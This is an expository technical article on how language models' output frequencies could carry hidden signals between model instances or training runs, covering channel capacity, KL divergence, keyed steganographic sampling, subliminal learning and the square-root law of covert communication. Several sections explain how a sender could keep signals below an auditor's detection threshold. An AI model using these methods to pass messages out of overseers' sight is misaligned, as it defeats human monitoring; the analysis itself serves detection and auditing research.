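# Hidden signals in the output frequencies of language models

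## How output frequencies could carry a signal

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a separate step then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and repeating it many times shows how often each one comes up. These counts can hold information that no single answer does, much as 80 heads in 100 coin tosses suggest that the coin is biased, which no single toss could show.

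A frequency signal is information carried by how often different outputs occur across many samples, rather than by the content of any single output. A reviewer who reads outputs one at a time would miss it. If one running copy of a model (an instance) could shape its own output frequencies, information might pass to another instance or a later training run without any reviewer seeing it. The sender shapes the outputs, the receiver reads the signal, and the auditor, called the warden in older work on hidden messages, looks for it.

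### Sampling, temperature and seeds

Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the standard formula that turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

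Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the distribution sharper or flatter. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives "heads" a probability of 0.7 and "tails" 0.3, or odds of 7 to 3. Changing the temperature raises those odds to the power 1/T. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 49 to 9, or 84% heads. At temperature 2 the share of heads falls to about 60%, and as the temperature approaches zero the share approaches 100%.

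The draw uses a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that expands one starting number, the seed, into a stream of numbers that look random. One common sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the next random number. If heads has the segment from 0 to 0.7 and tails has the rest, 0.42 gives heads and 0.81 gives tails. Another common sampler, the Gumbel-max trick, produces the same distribution by adding seed-derived noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picking the token with the largest sum. With either sampler, the same model, prompt, settings and seed should reproduce the same text, but Rinberg and colleagues point out that hardware and software effects often make repeated runs differ.

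Outside users cannot always control these settings. During the experiments for *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), the providers of the GPT-5.6 and Claude models did not accept a temperature setting, and the Claude provider did not accept a seed either. Outside users have to sample such models at the settings the provider has chosen.

The sampling distribution is the set of probabilities with which a model, given one prompt and fixed settings, produces each possible output. When a model answers in a single token, the logits show this distribution directly. When it reasons first, the logits for the final answer don't show it, because the reasoning may already have settled the answer. The practical way to learn the distribution is then to repeat the prompt in independent calls and count how often each output appears. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*,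 made 1,024 such calls for each distribution they studied. Asking for many answers within one call is a different experiment, because a model's second answer tends to compensate for its first, as Yang and Zhang (2025) found in *Failure to Mix*.

### A model that flips a coin

The running example is a prompt that asks a model to answer "heads" or "tails" as if tossing a fair coin. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this prompt to seven models at temperature 1, with 50 samples per item. In English, GPT 5.1 answered "heads" 84% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70% and Grok 4 Fast 34%. These percentages estimate each model's baseline distribution, which is its sampling distribution when no one is sending a signal.

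A baseline applies only to the exact prompt and model used to measure it. GPT 5.1 chose heads 84% of the time, but only 54% when the request was in Chinese. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, described the same coin in four ways and got four different patterns of bias. Training also changes the baseline. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, the reasoning model OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% of its probability on the digit 3, while the base model, before the later stages of training, gave every digit between 6% and 14%. Estimates also have sampling error, which for a 70% share is about 13 percentage points either way with 50 samples and about 3 with 1,024.

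From here on, the true baseline is 70% heads. Its entropy, the average unpredictability of one draw, is −Σ p log₂ p, or 0.88 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Entropy limits how much information the choice of a draw can carry, since a model that can only answer "heads" can't signal anything through its choice. Ordinary text offers limited room for a signal. Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *L² · M = C² Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*, collected about a million next-token distributions from the open model Llama 2. The average entropy was about 1.15 bits, and at roughly 40% of positions, only one token remained after the usual trimming of unlikely tokens.

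Suppose a sender uses the coin prompt to pass on one hidden bit. For 100 samples, it raises the share of heads to 80% to send a 1, or lowers it to 60% to send a 0. A run of samples during which the sender holds its signalling distribution fixed is called a block. A receiver who reads more than 70 heads as a 1 and anything else as a 0 will misread one or two blocks in a hundred. Blocks of ten samples would be much less reliable, because a 60% coin gives eight or more heads in ten about one time in six. A crude audit that only counts heads across the whole log can miss the signal. If the message has as many 1s as 0s, the overall share stays near the 70% baseline, and an auditor would have to count block by block to see the bias.

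KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it in 1951) measures how fast the evidence of a bias builds up. Suppose an auditor knows the 70% baseline and suspects that a block came from an 80% source. Each "heads" multiplies the odds in favour of that suspicion by 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and each "tails" multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. KL divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios when the suspicion is correct. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback Leibler information* gives the general formula, which for a list of possible outputs x becomes:

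D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

If P gives heads 80% of the time and Q gives heads 70% of the time, the KL divergence of P from Q is 0.037 bits per sample. A block of 100 samples from P therefore provides 3.7 bits on average, which typically multiplies the odds in favor of P by about 13. The receiver has an easier task because it only has to distinguish 80% from 60%, and a block sent at 80% provides about 13 bits for doing so. The order of P and Q matters, since swapping the 80% and 70% coins changes the divergence from 0.037 to 0.041 bits per sample.

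### Two older problems

Computer scientists described this kind of leak long before language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing that data to its owner. Some of the leaks he listed used what he named covert channels, which are paths that nobody intended for communication. In one example, the program varies how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, and a second program on the same machine detects the changes in performance. The channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code would still get the information through, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect was not zero. Blocking such channels completely could take a lot of resources, so he suggested limiting their capacity (the most information a sender can reliably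 get through) as a less demanding remedy.

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, posed the prisoners' problem in a 1984 paper. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but they may exchange only messages that the warden can read in full. His follow-up paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), gave a one-bit example of how they might communicate secretly. The sender holds two secret encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same innocent text. The warden decrypts it and finds nothing wrong. The other prisoner, who knows both keys, works out which one the sender used and learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and argued that detecting it could be as hard as breaking the cipher. It is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding the existence of a message inside ordinary-looking data.

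### Three kinds of signal

A language model, or the software around it, could in principle send a hidden message by disturbing something measurable, as Lampson's program does, or by choosing between options that look equally innocent, as Simmons's prisoner does. It could also leave a trace in its output frequencies without sending any message. These three cases are easy to confuse, and a defence that works against one may do nothing against another.

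The 80% and 60% blocks bias the frequencies. This puts the information in the counts, so anyone who knows the baseline and counts in the right places can find it. *Attacking and Defending Covert Channels and Behavioral Models* (Crespi, Cybenko and Giani, 2011) describes an example from computer networks. A naive code used just two delays between data packets, while the delays in normal traffic were spread over many values, so the distortion was obvious in a simple histogram. A model would also need enough control to hit its chosen frequency, which is hard. When Yang and Zhang asked models to answer "1" 49% of the time, the models nearly always answered "0".

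If the sender and receiver share a secret key that the auditor lacks, the sender can use it to choose individual outputs without changing the frequencies. For example, if a model's baseline is exactly 50% heads, the two can share a secret random list of heads and tails. To send a 0, the sender outputs the next entry on the list, and to send a 1, it outputs the opposite. Each toss carries one bit to the receiver, but the answers look exactly like fair tosses to anyone without the list. Crespi and colleagues describe codes that also preserve the frequencies of uneven coins. At 70% heads, these codes need about 1.13 tosses per message bit, compared with 100 in the block example.

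To hide a message in ordinary text, Gaure and colleagues replaced the sampler's random numbers with the bits of the encrypted message. Their scheme splits the candidate tokens into two groups of nearly equal probability and uses a message bit to choose the group the token comes from. A receiver who runs the same model with the same settings and prompt can reverse these steps to recover the bits. The scheme shifts the token probabilities slightly because the two groups rarely have exactly equal probability. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) instead uses the sampler's random seed as the message. The sampler runs as usual, and in the best cases the receiver recovered a 32-bit seed every time from 300 tokens of text.

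Strictly, none of these schemes produces a frequency signal, because the counts carry no information. They matter here because they show that outputs can carry a hidden signal even when their frequencies are normal. The schemes also depend on who controls the sampling. The model supplies probabilities, but the serving software picks the token, so whoever runs that software is the natural sender. A model that does not control the sampler would have to compute the right token from the key and give it a probability close to 1. It would also need something in the prompt that changed from call to call.

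Finally, a signal could arise without a code or any intention to send one. A model with some trait may produce slightly different frequencies from one without it, even on an unrelated task, and another model may acquire the trait by training on its outputs. Researchers call this subliminal learning, a name that recalls Simmons's channel for deliberately hidden messages. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes comes to name the cat as its favourite animal.

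### Who could receive a signal

The simplest receiver is a person or program with a log of many outputs. To read a signal from biased frequencies, the receiver needs enough samples in each block, a known baseline and an agreed code that specifies which prompts to watch, where each block begins and what a high or low share of heads means. With the wrong baseline, the receiver will misread the log. For example, GPT 5.1 normally gives 54% heads when the prompt is in Chinese, but someone who expected 84% and didn't know the prompt's language would mistake that for a strong signal. With a keyed scheme the log can be much shorter, but the receiver needs the key and often the model and exact prompt as well.

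A later instance of the model could be the receiver if the earlier outputs appear in its context, the text it takes as input. There is some evidence that models can do the statistical part of reading a message. Xiao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct lists of 100 computer-generated coin flips and asked whether each list came from a coin with a stated bias. Across eleven possible biases, the model rejected most of the wrong ones and made minor errors on the right ones. They also cite *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), which found that models with enough examples in context update their estimate of a coin's bias roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. To read a message, the later instance must also know the baseline and the code. Two instances of one model share the same weights, so they might arrive at the same code without exchanging it, but the coin experiments did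 not test that.

A model can also receive a signal through fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of texts. Fine-tuning moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in those texts. Nobody has to know the baseline or agree on a code, because the training fits whatever regularities the texts contain. It needs plenty of data, however (10,000 examples per dataset in the experiments of Nief and colleagues). In those experiments, the transfer of traits was fragile and depended strongly on the training method and the surrounding prompt.

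### Four views of the risk

One view is that any bias a sender can control will eventually carry a message, but slowly, because the receiver needs many samples. A second view is that any signal a receiver can read can also be detected by an auditor, since both can count the same outputs. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) applies this principle to groups of AI agents. It holds that detectability depends on the divergence between innocent and coordinated behaviour, and that a sender can reduce that divergence only by sending less. These two views are compatible, and differ mostly over whether speed or visibility is the more important limit. A third view is that a shared key hides the signal, which gives the receiver an advantage over the auditor. It differs from the second view over who holds a secret and who controls the random draws. A fourth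 view is that training can pass on traits without anyone intending it. If this is right, a trait can spread with no sender, code or key for an auditor to find, and the practical question becomes which training conditions allow that.

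## The view that the channel is real but slow

If a sender can set the probability of heads to any value, the draws are independent, and nobody is looking for a signal, a message will always get through given enough samples. Channel capacity determines how many samples it takes.

### What a count of heads can carry

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, applied the standard definition of capacity to leaks from secure computer systems. Call the sender's choice X and what the receiver observes Y. Before looking, the receiver's uncertainty about X is its entropy, H(X). After looking, some uncertainty remains, written H(X|Y). The difference is the mutual information, the amount that got through:

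I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

With the earlier 100-sample blocks at 80% or 60% heads, the receiver starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each block. Its occasional misreadings leave about 0.1 bits of that uncertainty, so each block carries about 0.9 bits. The sender can't change the noise, but it can choose which settings to use and how often. Capacity is the largest mutual information that any such choice achieves. With suitable error-correcting codes over many blocks, a sender can get arbitrarily close to capacity with very few errors, but it can't reliably exceed it.

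The 60% and 80% settings are only two of many. Let the input be any probability x between 0 and 1, and let the output be y, the number of heads in n draws. The chance of each count is then

P(y|x) = [n! / (y!(n − y)!)] · x^y · (1 − x)^(n−y)

Information theorists call this the binomial channel, and it also comes up in work on communication by molecules. When n is large, its capacity is close to

C(n) ≈ ½ log₂(nπ / 2e) bits

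where e is 2.718. The formula gives about 2.9 bits for 100 draws, 4.6 for 1,000 and 6.2 for 10,000.

Researchers had known for some time that capacity grows roughly as ½ log n, but Zieder, Favano and colleagues (2024) knew of no firm bounds on capacity and proved some in *Binomial Channel*. Their upper and lower bounds differed by a fixed amount, however large n became. Two papers from 2026 removed that gap in the limit by proving that the error in the formula shrinks to zero as n grows: *An Improved Lower Bound on Support Size of Capacity-Achieving Inputs* (Baniasadi, Favano and colleagues, 2026) and the longer *The Binomial Channel* (Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues, 2026).

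That guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes, since at 1,000 draws it still allows a gap of almost 4 bits. For practical purposes a simpler upper bound from Favano and colleagues, log₂(2 + √(nπ/2)), is better until n is close to a billion. Together with their lower bound, it gives these ranges:

| Draws in the block | Formula (bits) | Proved lower bound | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
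| 100 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |

When Favano and colleagues computed the capacity numerically for up to 350 draws, it lay nearer the lower bound.

A capacity of 4.6 bits is equivalent to a choice among 24 settings. If a sender spaced 24 settings as evenly as the noise allows, a receiver with 1,000 draws would misread about 3% of blocks, so the figure is realistic even for a single block. Each extra bit requires four times as many draws, so a 10-bit message in one block takes about 1.8 million draws, and a 20-bit message takes about 1.9 trillion.

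### Why capacity grows so slowly

Sampling error makes the channel slow. With 1,000 draws from a fair coin, the observed share of heads is typically off by 1.6 percentage points, and with 100,000 draws by 0.16 points. A hundred times as many draws lets the receiver distinguish only ten times as many settings. The number of distinguishable settings grows as √n, where n is the number of draws, and identifying one of √n settings conveys ½ log₂ n bits.

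A cruder limit is that capacity can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, as Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) show in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. A thousand draws can give 1,001 different counts, so the limit is about 10 bits. Noise makes neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, which removes roughly half of those bits.

The exact result comes from a problem in data compression. Suppose an engineer has to design one code for compressing n coin tosses without knowing the coin's bias. A code designed for the distribution Q wastes D(P‖Q) bits on average when the tosses really come from P, where D is the KL divergence. The engineer wants the design whose waste on the worst possible coin is smallest. That smallest worst-case waste is the minimax redundancy:

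R_n = min over Q of [ max over x of D(P_x‖Q) ]

R_n equals the capacity of the channel from x to the tosses. This is the redundancy-capacity theorem, which *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (Yagli, Altuğ and Verdú, 2017) states and generalises. Van Erven and Harremoës credit it to Gallager and Ryabko and describe capacity as a radius. In this picture, Q is the centre of the family of coins, and R_n is the distance from Q to the farthest coins.

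The mutual information is the average divergence of the sender's distributions from their own mixture. Replacing the mixture with any other Q can only increase that average, and an average can't exceed its largest term. The largest divergence from any Q is therefore an upper limit for every code the sender could use. The radius is the lowest of these limits, and the other half of the theorem is that the sender can reach it.

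Favano and colleagues solved the case of two draws exactly. The best Q gives zero, one and two heads probabilities of 8/17, 1/17 and 8/17. A coin that always lands heads or always lands tails has a divergence from Q of log₂(17/8), or about 1.09 bits. A fair coin, which gives the three counts probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, has the same divergence. No coin has a larger divergence, so two draws can carry at most 1.09 bits. A sender reaches this maximum by using each of the two fixed coins 15/34 of the time and the fair coin the remaining 2/17.

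For large n, the sender should also favour extreme settings. The count is less noisy when x is near 0 or 1, so more distinguishable settings fit there. Favano and colleagues show that a nearly optimal sender chooses x with density

1 / (π√(x(1 − x)))

which statisticians call Jeffreys' prior. It puts 41% of its weight on settings below 10% or above 90% heads, and only 6.4% on settings between 45% and 55%.

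This makes subtlety expensive. A sender might prefer to stay between 45% and 55% because an auditor would notice larger shifts more easily. It then has only 6.4% of the distinguishable settings to work with, which costs about 4 bits. Of the 6.2 bits that 10,000 draws could carry, about 2.3 remain, or roughly five settings. (The formula ignores what happens at the edges of the range, which adds between one and three tenths of a bit.)

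### More than two possible answers

A prompt that asks for a card suit has four possible answers, and the sender can adjust the frequency of each. For k possible answers, Yagli and colleagues give a formula that they credit to Xie and Barron:

C ≈ ((k − 1)/2) · log₂(n / 2πe) + log₂[ Γ(1/2)^k / Γ(k/2) ]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The values needed for four answers are Γ(1/2) = √π and Γ(2) = 1. The first term adds half the logarithm of n for each of the k − 1 frequencies that the sender can set freely; the last frequency is whatever remains. The second term measures the size of the whole space of possible distributions. It comes from Jeffreys' prior for k outcomes, whose density is proportional to 1/√(θ₁θ₂…θ_k), where θ₁ to θ_k are the probabilities of the answers. With k = 2, the formula reduces to the one for the coin.

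With 1,000 draws, a question with four possible answers gives about 12 bits, compared with 4.6 for a question with two. A request for a random digit, like the one Gu and colleagues used, has ten possible answers and gives about 30 bits. Adding possible answers helps much more than adding draws, since doubling the number of draws with four answers adds only 1.5 bits.

The formula is less secure than the one for the coin. It assumes that n is large compared with k, so it can't be used for 1,000 draws from a list of 1,000 words. Favano and colleagues also leave extending their analysis to more than two outcomes for future work.

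### The cost of holding the distribution fixed

All these figures assume that the sender chooses one distribution and keeps it for the whole block. If the sender can change the distribution and the receiver knows where each block begins, the same draws can carry far more. For 1,000 coin tosses, with any probability from 0 to 1 allowed:

| Draws per block | Number of blocks | Bits per block | Total bits |
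|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 | 29 |
| 10 | 100 | at least 1.57 | at least 157 |
| 3 | 333 | 1.25 | 416 |
| 2 | 500 | 1.09 | 544 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The figures for one, two and three draws use exact capacities from Favano and colleagues, because the large-n formula fails for such short blocks. For three draws, it gives 0.4 bits instead of the true 1.25. The figure for ten draws comes from a simple code that sets the coin to always tails, fair or always heads. A fair coin gives ten identical results with a probability of only 2 in 1,024, so the receiver almost never confuses the three settings, and each block carries nearly log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits.

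The difference matters for any message of useful length. Sending a 128-bit encryption key would take about 2 × 10⁷⁷ draws in a single block, but only about 4,400 draws in blocks of 100.

In the last row of the table, the signal is ordinary token choice rather than a frequency signal. The sender outputs heads for a 1 and tails for a 0, and anyone who knows that convention can read the message from the individual answers, in order.

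A sender restricted to small shifts also gains from changing its settings more often, but much less. If the probability of heads must stay between 45% and 55%, 10,000 draws carry about 2.3 bits as one block and about 10 bits as ten blocks. They carry only about 72 bits even if the sender chooses a new probability for every draw. No single draw is informative in that case, and the receiver needs an error-correcting code that spreads each bit of the message over many draws.

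A sender can change its settings between blocks only if it has information that distinguishes one block from the next. A model that receives the same prompt in separate calls has no record of earlier calls, so its distribution stays the same and all the calls form one block. The slow case is therefore the natural one for a model that acts alone. Software that counts the calls could change the settings at any point. A model could also change them if something in the prompt changed, such as a date or a serial number. Using different prompts has the same effect, because the model can have a separate distribution for each. Ten prompts with 100 samples each are ten blocks, and can carry 29 bits. An ordinary log of a model's work contains many different prompts, though most of them appear only once or a few times.

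### When a few bits are enough

Moskowitz and Kang argue that limiting a channel's capacity, as Lampson suggested, doesn't by itself make a system safe. In one of their examples, a channel sends its first bit without error in one tick of a clock, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate falls towards zero, and the capacity is therefore zero. Yet the channel delivers a 4-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. Another of their zero-capacity channels transmits 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards.

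A coin with a fixed bias behaves similarly. It carries 0.0046 bits per draw over 1,000 draws and 0.0006 over 10,000, and the rate keeps falling towards zero. An auditor who looked only at the long-run rate would conclude that the channel was harmless, but the receiver would have 4.6 bits after the first 1,000 draws. That is enough to pick one of 24 instructions agreed in advance. A single bit is enough to tell another instance whether an expected event has happened.

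Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion" to be used alongside capacity. It asks the system's designer to state what length of message may leak, how quickly and how accurately, before the leak becomes unacceptable. A designer might tolerate 10 bits leaking over a week but not within a second, and could tighten the limits for more sensitive data. The criterion doesn't supply values for these limits.

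Carrara and Adams (2016), in *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement*, distinguish systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information gets out from systems that fail only if information keeps leaking at a high enough rate. They argue that Shannon's capacity is the wrong measure of risk, particularly for the first kind. A system that guards a password is of the first kind. A system that guards a very large file, such as a model's weights, is closer to the second, and a channel that yields a few bits per thousand samples is little threat to it.

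The objection is that the channel's slowness does not make it safe. A further argument is that the channel may not be slow when outputs are long. A coin toss has one frequency to adjust, but a page of text has many, such as how often it opens with a question, contains a semicolon, uses "however" instead of "but", or ends with a short sentence. In the formula above, k is therefore much larger for long outputs.

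With two yes-or-no features, each output has one of four combinations, so k is 4 and 1,000 outputs can carry about 12 bits. If the sender adjusted the two features separately, they would carry 4.6 bits each, or 9.2 in total. The other 3 bits or so come from a third frequency, how often the two features appear together. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, too many for the formula at this sample size, but they would still carry 46 bits if adjusted separately. A hundred independent features would carry about 460 bits.

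Those totals assume that each feature's frequency can range from never to always, which would make the prose very strange. But small shifts are enough. If the sender sets a feature's frequency to either 45% or 55%, a receiver with 1,000 outputs misreads it less than once in a thousand times. A hundred independent features would then carry about 100 bits, even though the sender's distribution stayed the same for the whole run.

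In practice the number would be lower. Features of real text are not independent, since longer answers contain more of almost everything, and changing one frequency would disturb others. Many features also start far from 50%, so the sender would have to work around a different baseline for each. The receiver would have to know all of those baselines and which features to count. Models already have trouble holding one frequency in place, and the sender would have to hold a hundred at once.

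## The view that a readable signal is also detectable

Channel capacity doesn't account for whether an auditor could detect the signal. If the sender and receiver share no key, an auditor can read the same outputs and do the same calculations as the receiver. The auditor should then be able to detect any signal that the receiver can read.

### The same draws give the same odds

Take a coin with a baseline of exactly 50% heads, which keeps the numbers simple. To send "yes", the sender raises the share of heads to 60%. To send "no", it leaves the coin alone. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the 60% coin from the fair one is

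0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020 nats per draw

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits. Odds of 100 to 1 require ln 100, or 4.6 nats, so the receiver typically needs about 230 draws to be that confident of a "yes". An auditor who suspects a shift to 60% computes the same likelihood ratio from the same draws and reaches the same odds.

A smaller shift doesn't help the sender, because it slows the receiver as much as the auditor. Near a fair coin, a shift of d gives about 2d² nats per draw, so moving the coin to 51% instead of 60% makes the evidence build up a hundred times more slowly. The auditor and the receiver then both need about 23,000 draws.

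### How the evidence divides

The receiver and the auditor sometimes have to answer different questions. If the sender uses 60% for a 1 and 40% for a 0, the receiver has to tell 60% from 40%, while the auditor has to tell either from 50% without knowing which to expect. An identity shows how much evidence each gets.

Let M be the message and X the whole log of outputs. P_m is the distribution of the log when the message is m, P_0 is its baseline distribution, and P̄ is the average of the P_m, weighted by how likely each message is. For any log, the likelihood ratio of P_m to P_0 splits into two factors:

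P_m(X)/P_0(X) = [P_m(X)/P̄(X)] · [P̄(X)/P_0(X)]

Now take logarithms and average over the messages and the logs they produce. The average logarithm of P_m/P̄ is the mutual information between message and log. The ratio P̄/P_0 does not depend on the message, so its average logarithm is simply the divergence of P̄ from P_0. The result is

E[D(P_m‖P_0)] = I(M;X) + D(P̄‖P_0)

The left side is the evidence available to someone who knows which message to look for. I(M;X) is what the receiver learns about the message. D(P̄‖P_0) is the evidence available to an auditor who knows the code but not the message. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) uses the same identity with a different distribution in place of P_0. *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (Bloch, 2015) gives the version for a sender with two settings, one of which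 is the baseline.

In the identity, I(M;X) is the evidence the auditor loses by not knowing the message, and it can't be more than the length of the message. If the left side is 30 bits for some log and the message is 10 bits long, the auditor still has at least 20 bits of evidence that a signal exists. A sender who shifts frequencies can't easily avoid leaving such a surplus, because the receiver needs repetition or error correction to overcome the noise.

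For the earlier code, with a 70% baseline and 100-sample blocks at 80% or 60%, the left side averages about 3.5 bits per block. The receiver learns about 0.9 bits, and the other 2.6 bits are evidence available to the auditor. After eight blocks, the receiver has about 7 bits of message, and an auditor who knows where the blocks begin can typically put the odds that someone is signalling at more than a million to one.

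### A signal that single draws do not show

In the fair coin example, if the sender sets the chance of heads to 60% or 40% with equal probability for each block, the shifts cancel on average, as in the earlier code. An auditor who samples one output from each block will therefore get results distributed exactly like fair coin flips, however many blocks there are.

Two draws from the same block agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, whereas two tosses of a fair coin agree 50% of the time. The auditor can therefore find the signal by counting agreements within blocks. With only two draws per block, the auditor needs about 5,800 blocks to reach odds of 100 to 1. Longer blocks make the signal much easier to find, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the block length. A block of 100 draws has 4,950 pairs, and about 99 more of them agree than in a block of fair tosses.

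Over 1,000 draws, the left side of the identity is 20.1 nats whatever the block length. The block length determines how this total divides:

| Draws per block | About the message, I(M;X) (nats) | That a signal exists, D(P̄‖P_0) (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 19.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 19.4 |

With one block of 1,000 draws, the receiver learns a single bit (0.7 nats) with near certainty, and the auditor gets almost all the evidence. With blocks of one draw each, the signal seems invisible, and the receiver could in principle learn 29 bits.

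The table assumes that the settings of different blocks are independent. But at 0.02 nats per draw the sender needs an error-correcting code, which makes the settings of different draws depend on one another. An auditor who knows the code can work out which draws belong together and test them as one long block. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) point out that if the codebook is public, the warden can detect a radio transmission by decoding it as the receiver does. Wang and colleagues, who assume that the adversary sees the same outputs as the receiver, conclude that hidden communication is impossible without a secret key.

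Their conclusion concerns noisy signals. If the sender spells out the message directly in heads and tails, there is no noise to correct, and the log looks like random tosses if the message does. In practice, the sender would have to encrypt the message to make it look random. A sender who shares a key with the receiver can make D(P̄‖P_0) vanish even when the channel is noisy.

### Staying within an evidence budget

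A cautious sender could decide in advance how much evidence to leave. Suppose it allows 0.1 nats in total, over the whole log. An auditor can make two kinds of error, a false alarm when there is no signal and a miss when there is one. Bash and colleagues bound the sum of their probabilities with a standard result, Pinsker's inequality:

P(false alarm) + P(miss) ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

Here D is the total divergence in nats. If an auditor guesses without using the data, the false-alarm and miss rates sum to 1. If D is at most 0.1 nats, that sum is at least 0.78 even for the best possible test, so an auditor who accepts 5% false alarms will catch the sender at most 27% of the time.

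A sender who stays this safe can send very little. If the sender holds one shift d for 10,000 draws of a fair coin, the evidence is 10,000 × 2d² nats, so keeping it to 0.1 nats limits d to about 0.002. That moves the expected share of heads from 50% to at most about 50.2%, while sampling error alone typically moves the observed share by half a percentage point. I(M;X) can't exceed the left side of the identity, so the receiver learns at most 0.1 nats, or 0.14 bits. A longer log doesn't raise this limit, because the sender must reduce the shift to keep the evidence at 0.1 nats. With a million draws, d can be at most about 0.0002.

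### The square-root law

The sender can send a longer message if it shares a secret codebook with the receiver. The codebook assigns each possible message a different set of about 224 of the 10,000 draws. To send a message, the sender raises the chance of heads to 60% only on the draws in that message's set. An auditor without the codebook sees 50.2% heads overall, just as with the fixed shift, and has the same 0.1 nats of evidence. The receiver can check each set in the codebook for an excess of heads. The message can now be about 6.5 bits long instead of 0.14, according to the formula of Wang and colleagues.

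Halving the fraction of draws that the sender shifts halves the receiver's information but cuts the auditor's evidence to a quarter. When the log is four times as long, the sender can therefore halve the fraction and stay within the same evidence budget. This doubles the number of shifted draws, and so doubles the length of the message. The message grows to about 13 bits with 40,000 draws and 65 bits with a million. This is the square-root law of covert communication, under which the length of the message is proportional to the square root of the number of draws when the evidence budget is fixed.

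Bash and colleagues proved the law for radio channels with Gaussian noise. They also proved the converse, that a sender whose messages grow faster than √n will, as n increases, either be detected or fail to get the message through reliably, however long the shared secret is. Wang and colleagues extended the law to channels with a finite list of possible outputs and found the exact constant. They also showed that making a signal easier to read can shorten the hidden message. In their example, the output is normally heads with probability p, and the sender can switch that probability to 1 − p. The hidden message is longest when p is about 8.3%. As p approaches zero, both the receiver and the auditor can recognise a switched draw almost with certainty, so the sender must switch less often and the message shrinks towards nothing. An output that the baseline never produces is even worse for hiding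 a message, because a single occurrence proves that something has changed.

A similar law holds for hidden messages in files such as images. According to Bash and colleagues, a sender can safely change about √n of the n symbols in a file and so hide about √n · log n bits. The extra log n factor arises because the file reaches the receiver without noise, which lets the sender encode information in the choice of which symbols to change. Both laws hold because KL divergence grows with the square of a small shift.

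The codebook need not be very large. Bloch showed that a secret key of about √n bits is enough, and that the sender needs no key if the receiver has a better view of the signal than the auditor does. With language models, this could happen if the receiver had the full log and the auditor saw only one output in ten.

### When the law does not apply

Wang and colleagues call the baseline redundant if it equals some mixture of the other distributions available to the sender. The square-root law holds exactly when the baseline is not redundant. If it is redundant, a sender with a key can transmit a message whose length grows in proportion to n.

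In the coin example, a sender that can only raise the share of heads can't make its shifts cancel out, because any mixture of settings above 50% is itself above 50%, but a sender that can use both 60% and 40% can mix them equally to get exactly 50%. If a shared key determines which draws go up and which go down for each message, the auditor sees fair tosses, and the sender never has to reduce its shifts as the log grows. It can send 0.029 bits per draw, or about 290 bits in 10,000 draws, without leaving any evidence, compared with 6.5 bits if it were limited to upward shifts.

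With more than two possible answers, the shifts must cancel for every answer at once, which is impossible if, for example, every available setting makes some rare word more common. But a model that can move a frequency in one direction can probably move it in the other, unless the frequency is already close to zero or one. The square-root law is therefore a weak safeguard against a sender with a key and good control of its frequencies. Without a key, cancellation hides only the averages, and an auditor who knows the code can still find the agreements within each block.

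A sender might also change the baseline. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work in which the transmitter sends random noise whenever it has no message, so that its silence looks like a signal. They set this aside because many transmitters have to be off when they are not sending, but a language model produces outputs whether or not it is sending a message. If its ordinary share of heads varied between 60% and 40% from block to block, an auditor who had measured the baseline from the same model would regard the variation as normal. The auditor would need a baseline from another source, such as an earlier version of the model.

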